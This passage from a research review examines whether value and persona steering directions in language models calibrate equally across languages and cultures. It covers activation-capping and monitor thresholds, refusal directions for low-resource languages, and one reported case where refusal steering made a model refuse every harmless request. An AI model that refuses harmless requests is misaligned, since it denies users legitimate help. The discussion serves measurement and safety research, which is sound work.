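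### Different verdicts from similar reasons

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a comparable pattern in a broader set of languages. The researchers tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of their four benchmarks came from English and one from Chinese, and they translated these into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has dilemmas and human verdicts collected separately in each language. On the benchmarks from English, the models' verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish in 18 per cent of cases, from those in Russian in 20 per cent and from those in Chinese in 21 per cent.

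The reasons behind the verdicts varied less. Another model sorted Qwen3.5-27B's explanations into ten ethical traditions. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, was the most common in five languages, while Hindi explanations relied most on duty. A shifted intercept would produce this pattern of similar reasons and different verdicts. But the categories are so broad that two utilitarian explanations can disagree about whether a lie does more harm than good. The analysis of reasons also covers only one model, while the differences in verdicts cover all 13.

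On UniMoral, agreement with local people's verdicts was highest in English, with an F1 score (from 0 to 1) of 0.75. It was lowest in Hindi, at 0.32, and next lowest in Arabic, at 0.47, while Russian, Chinese and Spanish all scored between 0.57 and 0.63. These scores rule out translation as the only source of the English advantage. They do not measure a baseline, because a model can make many errors in both directions and still condemn as often as people do. Each language also has its own 194 dilemmas, so the Hindi ones may be harder.

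The study also found that, in the translated dilemmas, language about fairness made the models more likely to permit an action in English and less likely in Spanish. A weight that changes sign violates metric invariance, which is a more serious failure than a shifted intercept, and it conflicts with the stable priorities that Li and colleagues report. The methods may explain the conflict, because Farid and colleagues measured fairness with an English word list that they had machine-translated, and a poor translation could change the weights even if the models judged consistently.

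### A calibration study in 31 languages

The most complete comparison of a direction's calibration across languages is for a model's assistant persona, which is not a value in Schwartz's sense. Yoo and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B the same 50 questions in 31 languages, first with no role and then while it played 30 roles, such as a shaman or a soldier. They subtracted the average activation on fully role-played answers from the average on ordinary ones to get a direction that points from role-playing towards the model's default persona.

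They used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, as a rough measure of how much training text the language has, and compared that share with its results. The table matches their main findings to the levels of invariance.

| Measurement | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the English direction | 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish) | Configural |
| Length of the direction | Rises with share of web text (rank correlation 0.90) | Metric |
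| Default position along the English direction | Rises with share of web text (0.83) | Scalar |
| Default position against an English threshold | All 30 other languages fall below it | Scalar |

Noise explains little of the difference in direction. Correcting for it, using the agreement between repeated extractions (0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili), raises the Swahili cosine only from 0.38 to about 0.41. The directions still share some content. The researchers used a method that finds the words a direction makes the model more likely to produce, and in 30 of the 31 languages the first word it selected was one of five related nouns, most often "recommendations" or "policies". This partly supports configural invariance, but the support is weakest in the languages with the lowest cosines.

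If the change from role-playing to the default persona is the same size in every language, the length of each language's direction is relevant to metric invariance. The length is then a kind of loading, the distance the activation moves for one unit of that change. A monitor that uses the English direction measures only the movement along that direction, which is the length multiplied by the cosine with English. For English this is 23.2. The Chinese direction is the longest, at 28.3, but its cosine with English is only 0.62, so the monitor would measure 17.5. The same change in persona would look about a quarter smaller in Chinese.

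A lower default position in Swahili could have two causes. Yoo and colleagues suggest that in languages with little training text, the model's ordinary state is closer to role-playing, which would be a real difference in the model's state. Alternatively, an offset may move all Swahili activations down the English direction, whatever persona the model has. Such an offset does not affect the steering direction, but it changes every reading that the developer compares with a fixed threshold. An evaluator can tell the two apart by checking role-played answers in Swahili. If they have moved down as far as the default answers, the cause is probably an offset.

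The threshold comes from activation capping, a safety method that Christina Lu and colleagues designed in English. If an activation is too far from the assistant end, the method raises it to a minimum, set at the 25th percentile of their calibration data. English was the only language whose average default position was above that minimum. In the other 30, capping would alter the model's ordinary state, most of all in the languages with the least text. These are averages, so some individual answers in those languages may still be above the minimum.

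Chinese does not fit the trend. It has one of the largest shares of web text, yet its direction is less similar to English than that of any other well-resourced language. But its default position is the closest of all 30 languages to the English assistant end. A language can do badly on the configural measure and comparatively well on the scalar one, so evaluators should not infer one result from the other. Yoo and colleagues speculate that Qwen's Chinese persona includes more rule-following, since Qwen models avoid some political topics in Chinese, but they could not test this without the training data.

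The link with training text held under several controls. Using every role-played answer instead of only the convincing ones left the correlations almost unchanged, and dividing the length by the typical size of a language's activations lowered its correlation only from 0.90 to 0.82. The trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. Translation is a more serious concern, because a model translated all the prompts and nobody checked them. Worse translations into languages with little text could have produced part of the trend. In a behavioural test, steering along a language's own direction had a slightly larger effect than steering along the English one.

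### How an English threshold misclassifies unsteered answers

Suppose a monitor measures each answer's position along an English benevolence direction and flags answers that score too low. Unsteered English answers average 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The developer sets the threshold at the 25th percentile of these English scores, which is 8.65 if they follow a normal distribution. Unsteered Korean answers are equally benevolent and have the same spread, but an offset lowers their average to 8. The threshold is about a third of a standard deviation above the Korean average, so the monitor flags 63 per cent of Korean answers and 25 per cent of English ones.

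If the developer responds by steering the Korean model until its average score is 10, the monitor will flag 25 per cent of answers in both languages, but the Korean answers will be more benevolent than the English ones. Lowering the Korean threshold to 6.65 would correct the error without changing the model. This works only if an offset caused the lower Korean scores. If the Korean answers had scored lower because they were less benevolent, the new threshold would let through answers the monitor is meant to catch.

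Commercial systems show a similar problem with confidence scores. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three companies' classification services. A request counted as handled automatically if the service gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.9; otherwise, it went to a person. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna automatically handled 59 per cent of the English requests, 36 per cent of the Swahili ones and 27 per cent of the Javanese ones.

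Lower accuracy explains only part of this. Among requests that a service classified correctly in both languages, the English version still passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Comparing only correct answers roughly holds the construct fixed, as Meredith's definition requires, although a correct answer in Swahili may more often be a lucky guess. A standard calibration check, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, did not reveal the problem in gpt-6-luna. A model that is less accurate in Swahili still passes this check if its confidence is correspondingly lower.

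Yao and colleagues also gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that about 5 per cent of the automatically handled requests would be wrong. English still led the average of the other languages by 17.3 to 18.9 points. If the scores had differed only by an offset, separate thresholds would have removed the gap. The remaining gap suggests that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well outside English, which is closer to a difference in loadings. For a value monitor, the equivalent check is to set a threshold in each language and have people who haven't seen the scores judge whether the flagged answers are less benevolent than the rest.

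## Telling a change of language from a change of culture

Most tests so far change the language but not the society, so a model can pass them and still give poor advice to a family in Seoul. A single result for "Arabic" also has to cover Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, whose customs differ.

Changing the language doesn't reliably change a model's moral outlook either. Farid and colleagues related models' verdicts to the moral vocabulary of the dilemmas and found the same pattern in English, Russian and Chinese. Models were more likely to permit an action when the dilemma used words about care and fairness, and less likely when it used words about loyalty, authority and sanctity. Across all six languages studied, the patterns only partly matched those of human cultures. Even allowing for the machine-translated word lists, the result gives little reason to treat a model's answers in Chinese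 as those of people in China.

### When the sentence stays the same and the act changes

The questionnaire item "She does what her parents ask, even when she would rather not" is easy to translate accurately. Readers will probably see it as conformity where grown children usually live apart from parents who have their own income, because the woman complies to avoid upsetting people. But it can describe benevolence where parents rely on their grown children for money and care, because doing what parents ask is part of looking after them.

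In the factor model, the item then depends on two values:

expected score = τ + λ(C) × conformity + λ(B) × benevolence

Suppose the item's loadings are 0.8 on conformity and 0.1 on benevolence in the first society, and 0.2 and 0.7 in the second. One unit of steering towards benevolence then raises the item's score by 0.1 points in the first society and 0.7 in the second, so an evaluator who counts the item as conformity will wrongly conclude that benevolence steering also raises conformity in the second society. One unit of steering towards conformity raises the score by 0.8 points in the first society and 0.2 in the second, so the same evaluator will wrongly conclude that conformity steering mostly fails in the second.

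This is a failure of configural invariance, because the item belongs mainly to a different construct in each society. Retranslation can't fix it, since the words are already right and the two societies might speak the same language. It is also easy to miss, because benevolence and conformity are neighbours on the value circle and an evaluator expects each to rise a little with the other. The best check is to ask readers from each society why the woman obeys, or to have them rate her act for both values.

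### Crossing language with setting

An evaluator can separate language from culture by writing each dilemma in two cultural settings and presenting each version in two languages. The table gives invented steering slopes for an English benevolence direction.

| | Family in Chicago | Family in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 (the starting point) | 0.30 (only the setting has changed) |
| Korean | 0.45 (only the language has changed) | 0.25 (what most users in Seoul would get) |

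A study that translates its material compares the two cells in the Chicago column and finds that the slope drops by 0.05. A study that uses local material in each language compares the top left cell with the bottom right and finds that the slope halves, a drop of 0.25. The setting accounts for 0.20 of that drop, though it could easily be blamed on the Korean language.

The four cells can also show an interaction. If the bottom-right slope were 0.45 instead of 0.25, steering would work equally well for both families in Korean and would be weak only for the Seoul family in English, possibly because English text about Korean families often describes them from outside. Neither a translation study nor a study of local material would detect this interaction.

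Even with all four cells, the slope in the Seoul column could be lower simply because the scoring misses what counts as benevolent in Seoul. Raters who know both settings should therefore score the answers.

The simplest way for an evaluator to convey the setting is to state a country, and models respond strongly to that. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored answers from three unsteered models on a scale from individualist to collectivist. Stating the user's country moved the scores towards collectivism by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. With the country held fixed, switching from English to the user's native language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's less so. The third model followed the stated country regardless of language. A language effect measured in one model therefore may not have the same sign in another.

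The study calls this last pattern sycophancy to stated identity. A model that reads "I am from Indonesia" may produce a stereotype of an Indonesian, and *The Culture Within* (2026) notes that models often defer to cultural claims in a prompt even though these can be outdated or wrong. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) crosses prompts in English and Chinese with an American cultural prompt, a Chinese one or none, which separates the effect of language from that of the cultural label but not the effect of the label from that of the details of a situation. For a steering test, it is better to convey the setting through details in the story, such as who lives in the house, who pays the rent and what the neighbours expect, and to test the country label as a further condition.

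### Steering along the axes of the World Values Survey

No published steering study seems to fill all four cells. The closest one on values, *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026), keeps the language fixed at English and varies the target country. It uses the two axes on which the World Values Survey places societies, with five survey questions for each. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values.

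Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the ten questions into everyday dilemmas in English about family, work or the law, and the researchers selected 600 of them. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The score is the probability that the tested model gives to the secular or self-expressive option out of the two. The researchers assigned the letters A and B to the options at random, which avoids the problem with the fixed option A in the dilemmas about Chinese social values.

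They computed the directions by difference in means on half the dilemmas and tested on the other half. They steered Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The directions contain no information about any country. For each country, they chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to its survey position, and in the combined method they also gave the model a written profile of the country.

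The combined method significantly reduced the distance to the human position in 22 of 24 cases. With the profile and a direction, Qwen's distance from India fell from 3.59 to 0.63 units on the map. Telling the model only that it was a person living in the country made a significant difference in one of 12 cases. So steering can move a model's answers towards a country's averages, at least on these two axes.

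Steering along one axis also moved the model along the other. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it with the ratio

E = |change on the other axis| / |change on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means that only the intended axis moves, and 1 means that both move equally far.

| | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone, all dilemmas | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Steering with a country profile, all dilemmas | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
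| Steering with a country profile, law | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Steering with a country profile, workplace | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Trying to make Gemma one unit more secular also shifts it by about three quarters of a unit on the other axis. Adding the profile helped Llama most, but the two axes remained heavily entangled on workplace dilemmas in all three models.

### What 65 Vietnamese respondents showed

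Interpreting these ratios requires knowing whether the dilemmas measure what the survey questions measure. Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese people to answer the ten original questions and 30 of the dilemmas, three for each question. The results for six of the ten constructs were significant in at least one of two statistical tests.

That count makes the results look better than they are. Trust was one of the six, but its correlation was −0.30, meaning that people who said most people can be trusted tended to choose the distrustful option in the dilemmas. That result is significant, but it is evidence against the dilemmas because it runs in the wrong direction. The table sorts the ten constructs by axis.

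| Axis | Choices matched the survey answers | No significant link, or a reversed one |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God, respect for authority, obedience or independence in children, abortion | National pride |
| Survival to self-expression | Homosexuality | Happiness, signing petitions, security or self-expression as a priority, trust (reversed) |

The evidence that the second set of dilemmas measures self-expression is thin. Only one of the five constructs on the second axis has support, compared with four of five on the first. With 65 people, a correlation below about 0.25 would not reach significance even before correcting for the number of tests, so some of the failures may be weak correlations that a larger sample would detect. The respondents also came from only one of the four target countries.

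The researchers attribute some of the failures to the dilemmas covering different topics from the survey. The survey asks people how happy they are, while the dilemmas make them choose between happiness and duty. Similarly, the survey's questions about a country's priorities became dilemmas about one person's life choices. This is another form of the obedience problem, and it occurred without any translation.

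The correlation for obedience itself was fairly strong, at 0.41, meaning that Vietnamese respondents who said children should learn obedience tended to choose it in the dilemmas. But the survey classifies obedience as traditional in every country, and the correlation doesn't show whether these respondents value it as deference or as care.

### A fault or a faithful copy

In the survey data, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models' entanglement may reflect this human pattern rather than an artefact. The correlation can be roughly compared with the models' ratios. If both axes are in standard deviations, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average 0.474 units higher on the other. The ratios for steering alone, 0.72 to 0.81, are at least one and a half times as large, while Llama's ratio with a country profile, 0.53, is close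 to the human figure. However, the ratio ignores sign, so it would be just as high if the second axis moved in the opposite direction from the human pattern.

Some of the entanglement probably comes from the test material. Attitudes to abortion belong to the first axis and attitudes to homosexuality to the second, but the survey measures both with the same question, whether it is ever justifiable. A direction computed partly from dilemmas about abortion will therefore affect those about homosexuality. Dilemmas that set happiness against duty are similarly close to those about obedience and independence. An evaluator could remove these overlapping constructs and recalculate E. If E fell from 0.77 to 0.40, for example, the overlap would account for about half of the entanglement.

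A correlation between countries also doesn't show what happens when one value changes. Rich countries may be more secular and more self-expressive because wealth affects both. If so, making one person less religious might not necessarily make her more willing to sign a petition. Steering intervenes on a single model, so the human counterpart would be a study of how people's other values change when one value changes.

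Individual countries depart from the average pattern too. The researchers' profile of Mexico, built from survey averages, describes God as extremely important and homosexuality as often justifiable. That combination would be hard to reach for a model that has learned only the general link between the axes. Gemma, steered with a profile, ended 1.60 units from Mexico but only 0.75 from India, which fits this explanation. But it also ended 1.63 units from Denmark, a country high on both axes, so entanglement can't fully explain the distances.

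Entanglement is a fault for some uses of steering but not others. A model used to predict how average answers differ between countries should reproduce the correlation found in human answers. But if the aim is to make a model give more weight to religious duty without changing its views on petitions and trust, the correlation is a problem even when the model copies it perfectly.

### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

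Several studies presented as cultural steering test knowledge rather than values. A model may correctly state that Korean families visit their elders at New Year and still advise a user to skip the visit because of a work deadline. Another might give advice that puts family first but fail to identify which holiday matters. *The Culture Within* describes cultural competence as including interpreting a situation and acting appropriately, as well as knowing facts. In the work on culture neurons, silencing those neurons damaged performance on everyday knowledge more than on etiquette or values, which is another reason to distinguish knowledge from values.

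Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, studied what happens to cultural knowledge when researchers make a model's languages more alike. A model should give the same figure for the share of water in the human body in every language, but the emergency number it gives should vary. They tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in six languages on general exam questions and on questions about everyday life. They removed the country's name from the everyday questions, so the language was the only clue to the right answer. The four methods they tried all raised average exam scores, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered the everyday scores by up to 3.4 points, a loss the researchers call cultural erasure.

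They then steered the model with two directions. The English direction is the average difference between English questions and their translations. The local direction is the average difference between everyday questions that name the country and the same questions without it. Of the model's 48 layers, the English direction worked best at layer 20 and the local one at layer 28. In the original model, adding the local direction raised everyday accuracy from 47.6 to 48.7 per cent at layer 20 and to 55.3 per cent at layer 28. Using both directions, each at its best layer, gave an everyday accuracy of 55.4 per cent and raised the exam score from 58.9 to 59.4.

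The angle between the directions helps to explain this. In shallower layers they lie close to the same line, so pushing the model along one also moves it along the other, forwards or backwards. By layer 28 they are nearly perpendicular. This is evidence that the two interventions don't interfere, but not that the model has a special axis for culture, because unrelated directions are usually nearly perpendicular too. For value steering, this suggests that the best layer for changing language may be the wrong one for adapting to a society. Nobody has yet tested whether values follow the same pattern as everyday facts.

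The gains varied by language. At layer 28, the local direction added 12.7 points in Korean but only 2.4 in Arabic. The test also ties each language to one country. Only Spain's answers count as correct in Spanish and only Algeria's in Arabic, so a model that improved on the test might become less useful to someone in Mexico City or Cairo.

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) made this assumption more directly in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, which describes their system for a competition on cultural knowledge. They averaged a model's activations on ordinary sentences in one language, subtracted the average for other languages, and added the result while the model answered cultural questions. The multiple-choice questions were in English and named the place, as in one about which sport men in Ireland most like to watch.

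The system scored 86.96 per cent and came seventh of 17, but steering contributed little to that. In later analysis with several models, the largest gain for any single place was 1.5 points, and some places lost accuracy. Averaged over places, no setting gained as much as half a point. Random directions had almost no effect, so the language directions did have an effect of their own, though it was often unhelpful.

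This is roughly what we would expect if language and culture are partly separate inside the model. The prompt in the competition entry also stated the region, so the language direction had little cultural information to add. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that their directions conflate language with culture, since several Spanish-speaking countries had to share one direction.

### Countries that share a language

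In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) kept the language fixed and varied the country. Their 45,354 questions cover 15 places in five language groups. The Spanish group, for example, includes Bolivia, Mexico and Spain. The 52 topics include breakfast, greetings, inheritance and mourning. Each multiple-choice question lists the usual practice in every country of the group, so a model can't succeed by recognising the language alone.

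YaPO is a steering method that learns which sparse-autoencoder features to turn up or down so that the model prefers one country's answers. The table shows Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on questions that don't name the country.

| Language | Country | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States | 40.2 | 54.4 | 14.2 |
| English | United Kingdom | 23.2 | 39.1 | 15.9 |
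| English | Australia | 23.8 | 38.8 | 15.0 |
| Spanish | Spain | 31.8 | 43.5 | 11.7 |
| Spanish | Mexico | 13.3 | 27.2 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | Egypt | 36.0 | 43.6 | 7.6 |
| Arabic | Morocco | 12.6 | 14.0 | 1.4 |

The baselines differ more within a language than many studies find between languages. Guessing would get at least a quarter of the English questions right, so the unsteered model did slightly worse than chance for Britain and Australia and much better for the United States. It was probably giving American answers by default. Averaging the Arabic results would hide that steering helped noticeably for Egypt and hardly at all for Morocco.

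Dialect complicates these results because the options are written in each country's own variety of the language. A question from Portugal, for example, may open with a typically Portuguese interjection. A direction learned from Egyptian answers might therefore favour Egyptian wording, regardless of the practice described. Rewriting all the options in the standard language would test this. The reference answers are also a weakness. Gemini generated them in the role of an expert on each country, so they may be closer to how the model portrays Morocco than to what Moroccans do.

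The effect of steering also depends on whether the model picks a custom from a list or describes it in its own words. Steering with the plain difference in means raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions that named Brazil from 23.4 to 44.0 per cent, but lowered the rating of open-ended answers about Brazil from 5.96 to 2.66 out of 10.

The benchmark covers norms, such as how to treat a guest, as well as trivia. But its questions are about what people usually do. They don't cover what a person should give up to follow a norm, which is a question of values.

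### One fixed direction per country

Moral choices are a closer test of values. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Each dilemma isolates one of six attributes, such as age, fitness or the number of lives at stake. For each of 20 countries, the researchers compared models' choices with those made by people there in a large online experiment. Their misalignment score is the distance between the model's six preferences and the human ones, so lower is better.

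The unsteered score for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, was 0.454. The researchers computed one direction for each country from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for the answer of a local person with a typical value, and the other asked for the answer of someone with the opposite values. Adding the direction at layer 32 reduced the score only to 0.430. The researchers' own method reduced it to 0.346. This method has the model answer as four survey-based personas for each country, combines their preferences, and adds a running average of earlier decisions for the same country.

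A fixed direction is at a disadvantage in this test because it is the same vector in every dilemma, whereas a country's people may favour the young more and the fit less than the model does. Dao-Sy and colleagues tried only a simple version and note that a better search for directions might do more. The weak result is therefore a reason to doubt a single direction per country, but it doesn't rule out a separate direction for each attribute.

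The persona method's better score is also poor evidence that the model adopted each country's values. On two Qwen2.5 models, the researchers compared the adjusted preferences with those of people in other, randomly chosen countries. The adjusted preferences were no closer to those of people in the intended country than to those of people in the random ones. Giving the method another country's profile raised the misalignment score by only 0.001 to 0.021. Much of the improvement may come from making extreme choices more moderate, which brings a model closer to people almost everywhere. A steering study that reports a smaller distance from one country should also check the distance from other countries.

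Language and country also change together in these dilemmas, because the model reads each one in the country's own language. The study therefore fills only the cells of the crossed design where language and country match. Dao-Sy and colleagues add that country is a coarse stand-in for culture, since national averages hide regional, religious and migrant communities.

### A common core or local content

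How to interpret a difference between settings depends partly on an older disagreement about values. One view, which Schwartz's theory shares, is that people everywhere recognise much the same values but rank them differently. The human questionnaire results give this view some support, since most families of values had nearly equal loadings across 49 groups even though their intercepts differed. If this view is right, one benevolence direction could serve every society, perhaps at different strengths. Dang and colleagues' method relies on this assumption, using directions that mention no country and a strength chosen for each country.

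On the other view, a value gets much of its content from local practice. "Care for your family" gives little guidance until someone settles who belongs to the family and what they are owed. A steering direction derived from American examples might then be wrong for Seoul at any strength, because it pushes the model towards different acts from those the value calls for there. The separate directions in YaPO fit this view better, although they concern customs more than values.

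Equal loadings on a questionnaire don't prove that two societies share a value. Schwartz's items are abstract, so two people can agree that it is important to care for those close to them but disagree about whether a daughter should turn down a job to stay near her parents. Researchers also developed the items for use across cultures, which favours wording that leaves out local detail. Different acts don't prove different values either. If one society has pensions and another has none, people who care equally about their parents will do different things for them. And if values had nothing in common across societies, it would be hard to explain how people from different societies can disagree about what a child owes a parent, since they would be talking about different things.

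The crossed design can test part of this. In the earlier example, the slope in English was 0.50 for the Chicago family and 0.30 for the Seoul family. The evaluator can rewrite both stories to state the relevant facts, such as whether the parents have an income, who else can help them and what they would lose if their daughter moved away. If the slopes become nearly equal, the original gap probably came from differences in the circumstances the model inferred, and a common value with different applications explains the result. If the gap stays at 0.20 with the facts matched, local content becomes more likely. Readers in both cities should judge the same pairs of stories, because the model's answers about what a daughter in Seoul owes her parents may not match theirs.

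## Deciding how to deploy when invariance fails

A developer who has tested benevolence steering in English and Korean must still decide what steering to deploy for Korean users. Each level of invariance supports a different claim about the steered model, so the right response to a failed test depends on which level failed, and the developer may still be able to leave the steering on.

### What each failure rules out

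If configural invariance fails, the intervention should not have the same name in both languages. Suppose a company offers a setting called "more caring", but in Korean the direction behind it mainly makes answers more deferential. Adjusting the strength would mainly change how deferential the Korean answers are. The company can withdraw the setting in Korean, look for a direction that does change caring there, or, if users want a deference setting, offer the existing one under an accurate name.

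If steering moves the right items in the right direction but with different slopes, the developer can keep the setting's name, though a given strength no longer means the same thing in both languages. The developer should change the Korean strength only if steering is weaker in Korean. If the Korean items are less sensitive, the developer should change the questionnaire instead.

If only scalar invariance fails, the developer can say that the setting raises benevolence by the same amount in both languages, but not that the model ends up equally benevolent in both. Suppose the unsteered model scores 2.0 in English and 1.4 in Korean, and each unit of strength adds 0.5. A strength of 2 raises the scores to 3.0 in English and 2.4 in Korean, and reaching 3.0 in Korean would take a strength of 3.2. But if the original gap of 0.6 came only from the wording of the Korean items, the extra strength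 would make the model more benevolent in Korean than in English. Until the developer establishes scalar invariance, equal changes are a safer target than equal levels, and each language needs its own thresholds.

An inconclusive test does not count as a pass. The developer should decide before testing what to do if the result is inconclusive, because afterwards it is tempting to treat a wide range of possible ratios as a favorable result.

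### Recalibrating the Korean strength

The gains that Han and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.86 points in English and 1.29 in Korean at a strength of 4.0, show how recalibration works. To get the English gain in Korean, the developer would set

Korean strength = 4.0 × 1.86 / 1.29 ≈ 5.8

This assumes that the Korean score keeps rising in a straight line up to 5.8 and that the Korean items are as sensitive as the English ones.

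The English results are consistent with a straight line over a similar range. A line through the origin and the gain of 1.86 at strength 4 predicts 2.33 at strength 5, and the measured gain was 2.41. Results on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that this may not hold in Korean. Its gains at strength 2 were 1.22 in English and 0.44 in Korean, so the formula gives a Korean strength of about 5.5. At strength 4, however, the Korean score was 0.59 points below its unsteered level. In free-form Korean answers, doubling the strength from 2 to 4 raised the gain only from 0.41 to 0.48.

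The second assumption matters just as much. The free-form gains on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.03 in English and 0.93 in Korean, give a Korean strength of 4.4 instead of 5.8. If 4.4 is right, a developer who uses 5.8 would get a free-form gain of about 1.35 in Korean, nearly a third more than in English. The calculation also uses averages over ten values, so a developer who steers only benevolence needs the gains for benevolence instead.

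Raising the Korean strength to 5.8 to equalize benevolence might also give Korean users worse answers on everything else. Han and colleagues set 4.0 as the limit because higher strengths lowered the model's score on a knowledge exam too much. The developer could instead lower the English strength to 4.0 × 1.29 / 1.86 ≈ 2.8, which would give a gain of 1.29 in both languages if the English gain rises linearly with strength. English users would get less of the value, but the model's other answers would get no worse in either language. Leaving both strengths at 4.0 would give Korean users a weaker effect than English users.

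A developer who tests a steered model only with a knowledge exam can miss serious damage. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) applied a refusal direction from English to Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Exam scores fell by less than 0.35 points in every model. But with the basic method, any strength that had the desired effect on harmful requests also made Llama 3 8B refuse every harmless one. A direction built from sparse-autoencoder features avoided the problem.

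It is therefore better to treat 5.8 as a guess and approach it in small steps. At each step the developer measures, in Korean, the value score, the share of valid answers, general knowledge and how well the model handles ordinary requests, and stops if any of them crosses a preset limit. If that happens before the gains match, the developer can either accept an unequal effect or try a different method.

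### One direction, several or none

The main options differ in the data they need and in whose answers suffer when they go wrong.

| Option | Data needed | Typical failure | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One English direction | English examples, and tests in every language | Little effect, or a different one, where the model represents a language unlike English | Speakers of those languages |
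| One direction per language | Labelled examples in every language | Noisy directions from small samples | Speakers of languages with few examples |
| Mean of several languages' directions | Labelled examples in several languages | Loss of whatever is specific to one language | Speakers of languages unlike the ones in the mean |
| Prompting | A translated instruction, and tests | Uneven obedience to instructions | Speakers of languages in which the model follows instructions badly |
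| Training | Examples or a training objective that covers several languages | Side effects in the model itself | Potentially all users |
| No steering | None | The original behaviour continues | People whom steering would have helped or protected |

Much of the evidence for using a single English direction concerns refusal, which is easier to define than benevolence. According to Yoo and colleagues, *BabelSteering* (2026), by Stein, Meier and colleagues, shows that refusal directions from English can make models refuse harmful requests more often in other languages. That is encouraging for developers who have no examples in those languages, but they also need to know how large the effect is in each language and whether the models still answer harmless requests.

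Other studies suggest that the effect varies widely across languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian to 1 per cent, but worked much less well in languages that the model aligns weakly with English. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* restored refusals in four African languages without any data from them, while the same approach failed in Arabic at every strength. Arabic has far more text online than Igala, one of the four, so a developer cannot use the amount of text alone to decide which languages to test.

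Giving each language its own steering direction can have only a small advantage over using the English direction for all of them. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B towards its default assistant persona in nine languages, setting the strength in proportion to the typical length of each language's activations. At one setting, steering cut the rate of harmful assistance from 51 to 23 per cent. The only statistically significant advantage of a language's own direction over the English one was 1.8 percentage points, at a lower strength. These figures suggest that adjusting the strength of the English direction for each language would capture most of the benefit. The difference could still be larger than average in Swahili, whose own direction was least like the English one.

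Another way to adapt the model to each language is to adjust only the attention heads most responsible for harmful content in that language, as Banerjee, Layek and colleagues do in *Soteria*. This changes a small fraction of the model's parameters, and it reduced policy violations even in low-resource languages. The developer then has to test and maintain a separate change for each language.

A mean direction is a reasonable compromise when examples exist in several languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* compared a mean direction over many languages with an English one. In English, the mean direction barely changed the success rate, which went from 95.0 to 94.3 per cent on Gemma 3 and from 44.5 to 45.1 per cent on Qwen 3. In Icelandic, it did better than the English direction, which achieved 62.3 per cent, and the paper calls pooling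 languages critical for those with less text. However, sentiment is a simpler target than a value, and a mean direction for figurative language lowered the success rate in Bengali on one model.

Prompting is worth trying before any of these methods. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared ways of making a model's factual answers agree across languages, and measured how much each one changed answers that were already fine. The average change, calculated as a distance between answer distributions, was 0.0181 for steering, 0.0034 for prompting and under 0.002 for two versions of preference training. All of these changes are small, but steering caused about five times as much change as prompting. On one model, a plain instruction also worked far better than steering for figurative language in Bengali.

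Steering works better than prompting on some tasks. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues found it more effective at making a model answer in a chosen language, across 32 languages. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) recommends using steering alongside explicit instructions, because strong or badly placed steering can change an answer's meaning or make it incoherent. A developer who uses both has to test them together, since the instruction changes the baseline that steering acts on.

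Training takes more work up front but can make run-time intervention unnecessary. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to ordinary safety training that rewards the model for representing the same content in similar directions across languages. The method is meant for developers who lack large amounts of safety data in each language. It may cause the loss of local knowledge that Han, Agrawal and Briakou found, so a developer should test the trained model on questions about local life as well as on safety.

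Leaving steering off is the right default when the steering only serves a preference, such as a warmer tone, but a poor one when it protects people. In the study of low-resource languages and refusal, the unsteered model complied with 88 per cent of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. A developer who switches off an unreliable safety direction in these languages needs another protection that works in them, such as a separate filter, or should not offer the risky service there.

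### Mixed languages and languages without tests

Setting a separate steering strength for each language assumes that every message is in one language. A Korean office worker may write to the model in Korean, use English terms for half the nouns and paste in an English email. If the strengths were 4.0 for English and 5.8 for Korean, a language detector that switched from Korean to English halfway through would cut the strength by almost a third, even though the subject stayed the same.

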